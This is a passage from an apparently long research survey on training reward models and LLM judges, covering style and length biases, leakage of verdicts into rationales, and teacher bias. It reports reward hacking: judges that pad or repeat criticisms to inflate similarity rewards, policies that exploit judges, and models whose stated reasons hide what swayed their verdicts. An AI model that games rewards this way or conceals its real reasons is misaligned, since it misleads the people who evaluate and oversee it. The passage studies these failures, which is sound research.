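A model wrote the feedback in both settings of Ye and Benton's experiment. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares judges trained on human justifications with scalar reward models. Both use the same answers and start from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench overall and in two of its four categories. In Chat-Hard, judges must tell great answers from good ones, and Reasoning covers mathematics and programming.

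| Training target | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Llama as judge) | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| One justification per pair, then the verdict | 86.1 | 71.7 | 87.2 |
| Up to three justifications per pair, each with its verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| A sentence stating the verdict | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Only the number of the better answer | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
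| Scalar score, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Scalar score, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |

The result favors scalar scores. The best scalar model reached 94.1%, but it isn't a fair comparison because it also learned from separate ratings of helpfulness. The ordinary scalar model, which is a fairer comparison, was 3.4 points more accurate than the judge trained on full justifications and 1.5 points more accurate than a judge that names the better answer without giving a reason. Training on people's reasons therefore lowered the judge's overall accuracy by 1.9 points, even though its basic format stayed the same.

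The justifications did raise accuracy on Chat-Hard, from 80.0% with bare labels to 82.2%. Having several people's reasons for each pair made a large difference there. Accuracy fell in mathematics and programming. The annotators had mostly explained choices between answers to general requests, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that such reasons are hard to extend to specialized subjects. They also suspect that a model can derive its own reasons why one answer is better, and that these suit it more than a person's explanation. Hase and Bansal had offered a similar explanation for their null results.

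The training set had only about 6,800 pairs, with free-form justifications, and the judges learned by plain imitation. In *MM-RLHF*, by contrast, training a judge with a scoring layer on annotators' notes raised accuracy slightly. The benchmark also measures accuracy on fixed answers. The difference Ye and Benton found appeared only after policies had begun to exploit their judges, so both results can be right.

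### Format and size

Some of the difference between scalar and generative judges is unrelated to explanations. *RRC* (2026) trained one judge of each kind from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same labeled preferences. The generative judge was much better at ranking answers but only marginally better when used to reward a policy. The proposed reason is that a generative judge is trained to compare answers, but reinforcement learning uses the probability of its preferred verdict as a score.

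In *GRAM* (2025), the scalar judge did better on test data that resembled the training data, and the generative judge did better on data that didn't. Since a policy's answers drift away from the judge's training data, a generative judge could stay accurate for longer, even if it was trained without written reasons.

The comparison may also change with the size of the judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues evaluated RM-NLHF and other published judges on the same seven tests as their own method. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

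| Judge | Smaller version | Larger version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, not trained as a judge | 52.1 (7B) | 66.7 (32B) | 14.6 |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 (7B) | 70.4 (32B) | 12.8 |
| RRM | 59.0 (7B) | 70.1 (32B) | 11.1 |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4 (7B) | 73.0 (32B) | 9.6 |
| Best scalar reward model of each size | 68.7 (8B) | 71.8 (70B) | 3.2 |

At seven or eight billion parameters, the best scalar model leads RM-NLHF by more than five points. But the 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF judge beats a scalar model more than twice its size. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that generative judges benefit more from size than scalar models do.

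The first row suggests that the gain from size comes mainly from the starting model. Without any training as a judge, the large model scored 14.6 points higher than the small one, a larger gain than for any of the trained judges. Training on human critiques and labels added 11.3 points to the small model and 6.3 to the large one. The two models in the scalar row also come from different developers and were trained on different data. Raychev and colleagues kept the model family and labels fixed and found no special advantage for reasoning judges as size increased. In their fitted trend, doubling the judge's size added 136 Elo points to the policy when the judge answered immediately and 116 when it reasoned first.

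### Language labels for robot control

Robot control allows a more direct test of the effect of reducing text to a number. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots and vehicles on a few expert demonstrations and many flawed ones. A program with hand-written templates wrote three short descriptions of every action, covering progress on the task, whether the action was good, and how to move. A small language model, the captioner, learned to write these descriptions from the situation and the action.

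The robot's policy then imitates the expert's actions, with an extra penalty from the captioner:

L = max(0, ℓ(policy's action) − ℓ(expert's action)).

Here ℓ is the captioner's average loss per token on the expert's label. Suppose the label includes "move left", and the captioner's loss on the label is 0.2 given the expert's action and 0.9 given the policy's. The penalty is then 0.7. Training backpropagates this penalty through the captioner to adjust the policy so that "move left" describes its action better.

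Yang and colleagues also built versions that reduced each label to a single reward or to three categories. The table shows their success rates, averaged over eight tasks, for two types of policy.

| Extra training signal | Simple policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 79.1 |
| Label reduced to one reward | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| Label reduced to three categories | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| Label as text | 79.2 | 82.6 |

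Text did best with both types. The categories keep the distinction between progress, quality and direction, and Yang and colleagues say they encode the same information as the text, so losing that distinction can't explain the result. The advantage may come from what the language model had already learned about the words, as in the experiment where Abadal Lloret and colleagues labeled summaries from "Horrible" to "Excellent". With the simple policy, more than half of text's lead over the categories came from one task, hammering a nail, and the categories did better on two others.

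One task, closing a box, included a control with shuffled labels, which many studies of rationales lack. The simple policy succeeded 54.8% of the time without labels, 80.4% with correct labels and 55.6% when the team shuffled the labels between actions. The benefit therefore depended on the labels correctly describing the actions. Rewriting the correct labels in longer, more varied language reduced success to 68.0% and removed about half the benefit. With labels from OpenAI's o4-mini, the policy succeeded 55.2% of the time, no better than with shuffled labels. The o4-mini labels matched the template's advice on movement only 18.8% of the time. These figures vary a lot between runs, but they suggest that natural human explanations would be harder to learn from than the templates were.

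### Matching the two sides

A fair comparison must give both judges the same data, including the fresh answers collected during training. Otherwise, a weak scalar baseline can make any method look efficient. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) improved ordinary preference training by updating the reward model as choices arrived and seeking out answers the model was uncertain about. With fewer than 20,000 choices and no explanations, this method matched conventional training on 200,000. That tenfold saving is as large as some of those Ye and Benton report for written feedback, though the two studies use different baselines.

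The judges should also start from the same model, which isn't always easy. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained their scalar model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their generative judge failed to learn when trained from that model, so they switched to a related 49-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training both kinds of judge from both models would show how much the choice of starting model matters.

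Computation is harder to equalize because a reasoning judge uses much more of it per answer. An experiment could match it by using a larger scalar model or averaging the scores of several. The 14-billion-parameter judge that Liu and colleagues trained to give only grades still led to over-optimization, while a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did not, so a moderate increase in size isn't enough. They didn't test an average of several judges.

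Experiments with human annotators should hold annotation time equal, rather than the number of judgments. If choosing between two answers takes four minutes and explaining the choice takes two more, 1,000 explained choices take as long as 1,500 plain ones, so the scalar judge should get all 1,500. A third judge, trained on the 1,000 choices with the explanations removed, would show how much of any benefit comes from annotators choosing more carefully when they have to explain their choices. Ye and Benton's scalar judge was like this third judge, because the expert wrote a critique before giving each score.

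Finally, the comparison needs an evaluator that neither judge has learned to imitate. People who don't know which method produced an answer could evaluate it, as in the robot experiment by Nayak and colleagues.

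## How judges come to reward the style of an answer

In the word-limit example, reply B obeys the limit and is also the shorter reply. To see what a judge learns from this, suppose its score has only two parts:

r = a · L + b · S.

L is 1 if a reply obeys the stated limit and 0 otherwise. S measures shortness and rises by 1 for every 100 words cut. Their weights, a for L and b for S, start at zero. Reply B leads reply A by 1 on L and by 0.4 on S, and the Bradley-Terry loss raises each weight in proportion to B's lead on that property. A training step that adds 0.5 to a therefore adds 0.2 to b, so the judge also learns to reward shortness itself. More pairs like this one raise both weights together. Separating them takes a different kind of pair. For example, a pair in which both replies obey the limit and the longer one wins lowers b without changing a.

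In most preference data, careful answers tend to be longer and better formatted than careless ones, so judges usually learn to favor length, headings and lists.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a published reward model with eight billion parameters. The model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66. Training a policy against the judge magnifies this kind of error.

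If these numbers are treated as Bradley-Terry scores, the judge predicts that a person would prefer the long wrong answer to the correct one 54% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. But the best policy under a penalized reward multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β). With β = 0.1, the odds of the long wrong answer against the correct one grow sixfold, while the odds of the correct answer against the short wrong one grow by only 11%. Style is also easier to learn than content, because a policy has to learn the facts about each topic separately, while adding a closing remark can raise its score on almost every prompt.

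### How a judge's stated reasons change

A generative judge writes down its reasons, so researchers can check how often they concern style. Wang, Liu and colleagues sorted the reasons into three groups. Evidence-grounded reasons cite something specific, such as the exact location of an error. Criterion-grounded reasons name a standard but no particular fault, as in "the code has a logical error". Generic or style-based reasons are broad claims such as "Response B is more detailed".

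Before training, the judge mostly gave reasons grounded in evidence. Training on outcomes alone shifted it toward the two vaguer groups of reasons. Training that also rewarded human reasons raised the share of evidence-grounded reasons to 98.7%.

The team then had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, check every reason for seven flaws.

| Flaw | What the reason does |
|---|---|
| Style only | discusses format, length or tone instead of content |
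| Generic correctness | calls an answer more correct without evidence |
| Generic relevance | calls an answer more relevant without pointing to any content |
| One-sided praise | praises one answer without comparing it to the other |
| Unfalsifiable | makes a claim that nobody could check against the answers |
| Non sequitur | draws a conclusion that does not follow |
| Contradiction | conflicts with another reason on the same list |

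One-sided praise rose most under outcome-only training, from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%. Style-only and unfalsifiable reasons also became much more common. When the reward included human reasons, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%, style-only reasons returned almost to their original rate, and generic and unfalsifiable reasons nearly disappeared.

Both versions of the judge earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts throughout training, so the outcome-only judge lost almost no reward as its reasons got worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that checking evidence takes effort and rarely changes a two-way verdict, so a judge stops checking and relies on easier cues.

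The rise in flaws is evidence of how judges trained with an outcome-only reward develop, because that reward does not require one-sided praise. The fall is less informative. The human lists of reasons contain neither generic remarks nor praise, so a judge rewarded for matching them would stop writing both, whether or not it evaluated the answers more carefully.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in vocabulary. On the HelpSteer3 validation set, critiques from the RM-NLHF judge contained 4,436 distinct adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained the same way on verdicts alone. The RM-NLHF judge used "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, while the outcome-only judge used "comprehensive", "clear" and "engaging" more often. This is weak evidence of what each judge rewards, because longer critiques would also contain more distinct words, and a judge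 can learn annotators' vocabulary without judging as carefully as they do. The shorter answers of the policy trained with the RM-NLHF judge are better evidence. A policy learns only from a judge's verdicts, not its wording, so this judge's verdicts probably rewarded length less.

### Right and wrong answers in three styles

RM-Bench tests verdicts directly, using a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. In the chat category, Liu, Yao and colleagues inserted factual errors into correct answers, and people verified each error. For mathematics and programming, the team sampled many answers and used reference solutions or software tests to find a correct one and an incorrect one.

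GPT-4o then rewrote every answer so that each existed in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the markup used for headings, bold type and bullet points. In the chat category, the correct answers average 40, 351 and 423 tokens in these styles.

Pairing three correct versions with three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. The correct answer is more elaborate in the three "easy" ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the three "hard" ones. A judge that ignored style would do equally well on all three types. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the models tested.

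| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, 70.1%, but did worse than chance on hard comparisons. Its accuracy on hard mathematics comparisons was 28.4%. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does best when the correct answer is the plainer one.

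Measured in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), style affected the Skywork model's judgments roughly as much as correctness did. Its accuracy was 74.7% when both answers had the same style, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.08. The log-odds rose by 1.01 when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and fell by 1.22 when it had the plainer one.

People may reasonably prefer a detailed answer to a short one when both are correct. In the hard comparisons, however, the more elaborate answer is wrong, so its detail is not a good reason to prefer it.

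The bias also seems to carry over to policies. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different preference datasets, and the policies trained against them. Reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced policies whose benchmark scores depended less on length and Markdown, though four models are too few to establish how strong this relationship is. Judges have improved since 2024, and those that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained score far higher on RM-Bench than any in the table.

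### Changing one property of an answer

RM-Bench covers only length and Markdown. Jiang and colleagues use contrastive edits to study other properties, including assertiveness, clarity and neutrality. GPT-4o receives two answers and one of 15 attributes, finds the words relevant to that attribute, and rewrites the text around them to make the winning answer worse on the attribute or the losing answer better. If the reward model's preference flips, the attribute probably influenced its choice. The share of comparisons that flip measures the reward model's overall sensitivity to that attribute.

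In one example, two small reward models of the same design both preferred an answer that withheld private information about a phone number's owner. The first model's score fell most after edits to the answer's appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness and informativeness, and each of these edits reversed its preference. For the second model, only the edits to sensitivity and informativeness did so. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had the more trustworthy basis for the same preference. Edits also exposed faults in the second model, which scored a refusal to advise on dog-fight betting higher after an edit made the refusal disrespectful. Two models with eight billion parameters had similar weaknesses.

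The edits are less precise than their name suggests. On the harmlessness dataset, the average word-level distance between original and edited answers was 0.65, where 0 means no change, so an edit meant to change one attribute could easily have changed others.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to propose the properties itself. The model reads a prompt and two answers that a reward model has scored, and describes behaviors that might explain the difference in scores, such as "uses more definitive wording". To test each description, another language model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer descriptions that passed both tests over those that didn't.

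On new pairs scored by FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, 48.4% of the explainer's descriptions passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 21.1% of attributes chosen from Jiang and colleagues' fixed list. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass. So the explainer finds behaviors that affect the score, but more than half of its plausible-sounding explanations fail.

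He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and found six ways in which an answer might earn a higher score without being better:

- padding, which repeats the same content at greater length;
- polished or technical wording;
- restating the user's own context;
- adding related topics that nobody asked about;
- assertive wording, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect";
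- precise confidence ranges that make an answer look well calibrated.

They then tried to remove these biases by using GPT-4o to insert the behaviors into rejected answers and training the reward models to keep preferring the chosen ones. They trained a control version on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial tricks, on that benchmark's style category alone, and on JudgeBiasBench.

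| Reward model and extra training | RewardHackBench | Style category | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B, none | 70.2 | 72.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, ordinary data | 76.2 | 75.7 | 70.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, targeted data | 78.7 | 75.1 | 74.5 |
| FsfairX, none | 70.2 | 74.6 | 62.6 |
| FsfairX, ordinary data | 74.8 | 79.8 | 65.1 |
| FsfairX, targeted data | 77.8 | 78.8 | 70.4 |

Targeted data had a clear advantage on JudgeBiasBench. On RewardHackBench, more than half of the improvement came from training on additional preferences of any kind. In the style category, where targeted data should have helped most, it did slightly worse than ordinary data. A third reward model, from the Skywork series, barely changed with either kind of data.

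### Measurements from 2026

Large language models that act as judges without special training have style biases too. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. An unbiased judge should declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred Markdown minus the share in which it preferred plain prose. A second set of pairs tested length the same way, with one answer padded to about 2.8 times the length of the other.

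| Judge | Bias toward Markdown | Bias toward length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be fair. To check this, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample is small, but the gap at the upper end is too large to dismiss. Some model judges favor longer answers and others favor shorter ones, so a single correction for length would help some and hurt others. Models newer than these judges, which date from 2024 and 2025, may behave differently.

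Correcting for a bias can also make it worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a method for removing length bias from several open reward models. Skywork models, whose developers had already trained them against length bias, needed only small corrections. For a model from the research institute AllenAI, the correction raised the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44.

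Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) report in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that cues of confidence and verbosity shifted both judges' verdicts and their explanations, even when the summaries were identical. If an explanation can change while the text it describes stays the same, it isn't a reliable account of that text.

### Whether stated reasons drive verdicts

A judge could learn to write careful critiques and still choose the longer answer. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the judge's reasons, its verdicts began to contradict those reasons.

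Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, looked for influences that judges don't mention. They attached invented labels to pairs of answers, such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)", and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points toward the answer labeled new, and GPT-4o never mentioned the date in its reasons. On creative writing, the swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and Haiku never mentioned the date either. On factual questions, Gemma 3 cited the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their choices still moved by more than 30 points.

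A list of reasons that never mentions style doesn't prove that style had no effect. However, this experiment asked for the choice before the reason, so a judge that followed this order had already chosen when it began to explain. The generative judges in training experiments write their critiques first, so the critique can at least influence the verdict.

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on such judges. It describes DeCert, a training method from October 2026 that uses no human rationales and scores a critique on whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important issues, and whether it supports its verdict. For general requests, correctness and following instructions each carry a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. If a critique establishes only that B is clearer, A could still be better in every other way. B's worst-case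 margin is then 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, which the method rescales to a support score of 0.15 out of 1. If a critique shows that A broke the word limit and that the replies tie on correctness and completeness, only clarity is left open. B's worst-case margin is then 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, and the support score is about 0.58.

To test whether critiques respond to evidence, Sun and colleagues made small edits to answers that changed an important issue, for example by fixing a fault. After DeCert training, a judge based on Llama 3.1 updated its assessment of the edited issue 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%. The share of critiques that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. The critiques therefore depend more closely on the answers, but Sun and colleagues say their analyses don't establish whether the verdict depends on the critique.

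DeCert adds about 3,000 training pairs in which both critiques reach the correct verdict and only their quality differs. Adding these pairs to outcome-only training raised the share of comparisons that the Llama judge got right in both answer orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. Since both critiques in each added pair reach the same verdict, better critiques probably did lead to better verdicts. But the extra pairs also meant more training, and a control with the same critiques ranked at random would show whether their quality was responsible.

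Accuracy on RM-Bench is more direct evidence about style. When Wang, Liu and colleagues based the reward on human reasons, their larger judge's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 74.9% in the chat category and stayed about the same in mathematics. These figures average the easy, normal and hard comparisons, so the judge may have become better at spotting errors without becoming less sensitive to style. Comparing its hard accuracy with its normal accuracy would separate these two effects. The later comparison by Li, Wang and colleagues found no RM-Bench gain from the same reward.

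These tests change the answers, their labels or the training data. A more direct test would keep the answers fixed and change the critique. A researcher could stop a judge after it writes "A breaks the limit", replace the sentence with "B breaks the limit", and let the judge continue to its verdict. If the judge still chose B as often as before, the original reason would have had little influence on the choice, even if it was accurate.

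## How the wording of rationales leaks into the judge

Besides the biases from answer style described in the previous section, a judge that learns from explanations can pick up shortcuts from the explanations themselves. For example, "B is better because A breaks the limit" states the verdict in its first three words, has a certain length and tone, and reflects its writer's habits. A judge can learn any of these instead of the rule about the limit.

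### Rationales that name the winner

If the training rationales state the verdict, a judge that takes them as input can reach perfect accuracy by copying the verdict. A judge that does this never learns to compare the replies, and in use it repeats the verdict of whichever model writes its rationales. Most of the human rationales in HelpSteer2-Preference state the verdict, and a filter like the one in RationalRewards would keep them.

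Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured this kind of leakage in older explanation datasets. They tested how well an observer, a small language model, could predict a model's answer from its explanation. The observer trained on questions and explanations together, but the team randomly hid one or the other so that it could later predict from the question alone, the explanation alone, or both. An explanation leaks if the observer gets the answer from the explanation alone.

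In one question, the answer choices for what runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to were passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" leaks because it contains the answer. By this test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leaked.

The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) sorts explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups. In each group, it takes the observer's accuracy with the question and explanation, minus its accuracy with the question alone. LAS is the plain average of the two results, whatever the size of the groups. Here is an invented example with 100 rationales for preference pairs:

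| | 80 leaking rationales | 20 non-leaking rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Observer right from the prompt and replies | 60 | 12 |
| Observer right with the rationale added | 80 | 11 |
| Gain | +25 points | −5 points |

Overall, the rationales raise the observer's accuracy by 19 points, from 72% to 91%. LAS is only 10 points because it averages the 25-point gain from rationales that give away the winner with the 5-point loss from those that don't. In a more extreme, real case, the observer predicted 93.7% of one model's answers on e-SNLI when given its explanations, but LAS was −15.8 because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead. Human explanations scored 4.3 on e-SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E.

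The adjustment only partly corrects for leakage. The explanation about runners leaks, yet it gets the highest possible score for a single example because the observer got that question wrong without it. A bare "B is better" could get the same score. Averaging the two groups only limits the weight of such cases to half.

The test also needs changing for preference data. An observer that gets no information from a rationale still picks the right reply half the time, so the test would count half of all harmless rationales as leaks. Hase and colleagues also tried grading leakage by the observer's calibrated probability instead of by whether its guess was right. This typically changed their scores by less than a point, and it suits two-way choices better. Automatic checks can also miss leaks. When three of the researchers took the observer's role, they found leaks in 87 of 214 explanations that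 the model had counted as non-leaking.

People seem to like explanations that leak the answer. When crowdworkers rated the quality of explanations, leakage was the best predictor of a high rating. Training a model to write explanations that people rate highly could therefore increase leakage. Hase and colleagues also suggest that models learn so little from human explanations partly because they focus on the leaked answer and neglect the rest.

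To discourage leaking, the team trained models with a penalty. One version rewards an explanation by

α · P(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) · P(answer | explanation),

where P is the observer's probability for the model's answer. With α = 0.5 and invented probabilities, three rationales for the word-limit pair would earn the following rewards:

| Rationale | P with prompt and replies | P from the rationale alone | Reward |
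|---|---|---|---|
| "B is better" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "A breaks the limit" | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| "The prompt allows at most 60 words" | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The formula favors the sentence that says what to check and gives almost no credit to "A breaks the limit", which is a good reason. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, and a good reason often implies the conclusion. But for a judge that reads rationales, the third sentence is safer because the judge still has to count the words. The yes-or-no rubrics in C2 have this form, although C2 also had to train its judge to reject misleading rubrics.

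A variant of the penalty reduced leakage on CoS-E from 85.6% to 75.2% for one model, with no significant loss of accuracy. Of the four combinations of model and dataset trained with this variant, only one showed a statistically significant change in leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS).

A simpler remedy is to keep the verdict out of the text. EnGRICH, in which a judge revises failed evaluations with the help of a checklist, does this in three places. Li, Wang and colleagues forbid the checklist writer to name an overall winner. They delete the final choice from a critique before the verifier reads it, so the verifier can't give a vague critique credit for its verdict. They also leave out of the revision prompt both the correct label and the fact that the first verdict was wrong, because the judge could otherwise simply switch its verdict.

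Some hints about the correct verdict remain. A checklist point such as "Response A exceeds the 60-word limit" still favors B, and EnGRICH requests a revision only when the verdict was wrong, so the request itself is a hint. It then accepts any properly formatted revision that reaches the right verdict, though the paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee better evidence. The paper's four main ablations remove other components, so they don't show how much these precautions help.

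### Good prose with the wrong answer

A judge that learns by comparing explanations may mostly learn to recognize good writing. Liao, Li and colleagues studied this in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Label-Sensitive Reward for Natural Language Understanding* (2024), using models that classify text, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive. Each model writes a rationale and then names a class, much as a generative judge writes a critique and then gives a verdict.

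For ordinary reinforcement learning, the team sampled several outputs for each text, and GPT-4 ranked them. In more than 75% of the resulting pairs, and more than 90% on three of the eight tasks, both outputs named the same class and differed only in their rationales. The reward model was therefore trained mostly on which rationale read better, with few examples to teach it that a wrong class matters more.

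One review described a violent film that gives "brutal birth to an unlikely, but likable, hero". The policy trained on the ordinary reward generated a long argument that the review was negative and discounted "likable, hero" as sarcastic or grudging, while the policy trained with the new method identified the phrase as praise.

That method pairs outputs that give different classes. GPT-4 writes one rationale for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen wrong class, and is told to sound confident in both. The output with the correct class is always marked as the better one. Since GPT-4 writes both rationales in the same tone, good prose no longer predicts the winner, and the reward model has to compare the class with the text. GPT-4 did not always readily defend a wrong class, so the team revised the prompts and filtered out failed rationales. If the remaining false rationales still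 sound strained, the reward model could learn to detect that instead.

The team tested both kinds of reward model on new pairs with one correct and one incorrect class. Across five base models, the ordinary reward models preferred the correct output 75% to 81% of the time and the new ones 89% to 92%, so the ordinary ones made about twice as many mistakes. The new method has an advantage in this test because the pairs resemble those used to train its reward models.

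The policies improved less. On average, they scored 0.69 points higher than policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 1.54 points higher than models fine-tuned without rationales. About half of the second gain came from fine-tuning on rationales, and almost none came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

The new reward ignores the quality of the prose, and GPT-4 judged the resulting rationales to be no better than before reinforcement learning. Liao and colleagues therefore combined the two reward models:

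R = min(r_label, λ) + r_prose.

Here r_label comes from the reward model trained on differing classes and r_prose from the ordinary one. In the experiments, r_label reached about 5, while r_prose stayed within 1. Suppose λ caps r_label at 3. An output with the correct class might have r_label = 5 and r_prose = 0.2, for a total of 3.2. Better prose could raise this to 3.8, but a higher r_label would add nothing. An output with the wrong class might have r_label = −1, and its total would stay near zero even with excellent prose.

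With the combined reward, policies were nearly as accurate as with r_label alone. GPT-4 rated their rationales better than the fine-tuned model's in 38% of comparisons and worse in 26%, almost the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning. GPT-4 also wrote the training rationales and ranked the pairs, so these results may partly reflect its own preferences. One of the paper's examples of a better rationale uses Markdown and adds an extra category of analysis, but its conclusion is still that grating a carrot and grating an orange food have little in common.

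Judges trained with RM-NLHF or EnGRICH are less exposed to this problem, because a critique earns credit only if the verdict is correct. But that rule can't help when two outputs reach the same answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared pairs of responses with identical answers that a cue in the prompt had influenced, where only one response admitted the influence. GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, preferred the response that hid it in 63% of cases for a Gemini reasoning model and 71% for a Qwen one. Admitting the influence probably makes a response look less sound. Choosing the shorter response also favored concealment, in 69% to 82% of cases. Rewarding concise, confident explanations may therefore train a model to leave out its real reasons.

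### Padding and repetition

The similarity score in RM-NLHF combines precision and recall, but Wang, Wang and colleagues first tried recall alone. Recall doesn't penalize extra criticisms, so the judge learned to list far too many. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

The combined score, F1, makes this kind of padding costly. Suppose the annotator made two points:

| Judge's critique | Precision | Recall | F1 |
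|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, one of which matches | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twelve points, two of which match | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| One point, which matches | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Padding the list to twelve points doubles recall but lowers F1.

Before training, recall had looked like the better measure. On the 49 critiques the team labeled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall over all points was the most accurate method, at 93.9%, compared with 91.8% for its F1 over the main points.

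F1 was also vulnerable. In long training runs with F1 and MetaRM, the judge began to repeat the same criticism. Its outputs became extremely long, and its process reward rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The sum of the two rewards can hide this kind of failure, which is easy to spot when they are plotted separately.

Repeating a point may raise a judge's similarity score by getting around one-to-one matching. As in rationale consistency, each of the judge's points can match only one human point. But if the scorer counts three copies of "A is badly written" as three points, each copy could match a different human point. Wang, Wang and colleagues added a repetition check to the start of the scoring prompt, and any critique it flags now gets a similarity of zero. A language model performs this check, so a judge might still avoid the zero by rewording the same complaint.

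EnGRICH doesn't penalize remarks outside its checklist either, so a model could pad its critiques in the same way, although vague or partial coverage of a point gets no credit. EnGRICH's critiques showed no sign of padding, since they were about as long as those of the other methods. But EnGRICH's training made only one pass over the data, and the repetition in RM-NLHF appeared late in long runs.

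### The author's habits

A judge that imitates rationales can also pick up its teacher's favorite phrases and opinions. The phrases are mostly harmless unless they affect verdicts, but the opinions are more serious because the judge can pass them on to every policy it trains.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) documents a related bias, in which a language model judge favors answers from a student model trained on data the judge generated. Every judge in the main experiment showed this bias, which was stronger for smaller students and hard to detect on subjective questions. These students had learned to write answers, so the result doesn't show that a student trained as a judge learns its teacher's preferences. But it does mean that the model that wrote the rationales shouldn't also evaluate the trained policy.

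A teacher model can pass its opinions on to the judge even when its instructions contradict them. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose between answers guided by Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its own model should behave. The researchers then fitted a reward model that assigns a weight to each behavior on a rubric. The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive.

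Because the weights are visible, a developer can find and correct such a bias. The researchers also fitted a version in which desirable behaviors can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights, and their analyses gave similar results. A rubric also makes it harder for a reward model to learn biases that the rubric doesn't describe, such as rewarding the teacher's stock phrases. But the model is equally unlikely to learn a good reason that the rubric leaves out.

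In Ye and Benton's distillation experiment, gradings in the judge's own words worked as well as the expert's text, which is indirect evidence that the expert's exact phrasing added little. Their filter for gradings that mention the hidden critique would catch "as the reviewer points out", but it could miss a confident claim that the judge could only have taken from the critique.

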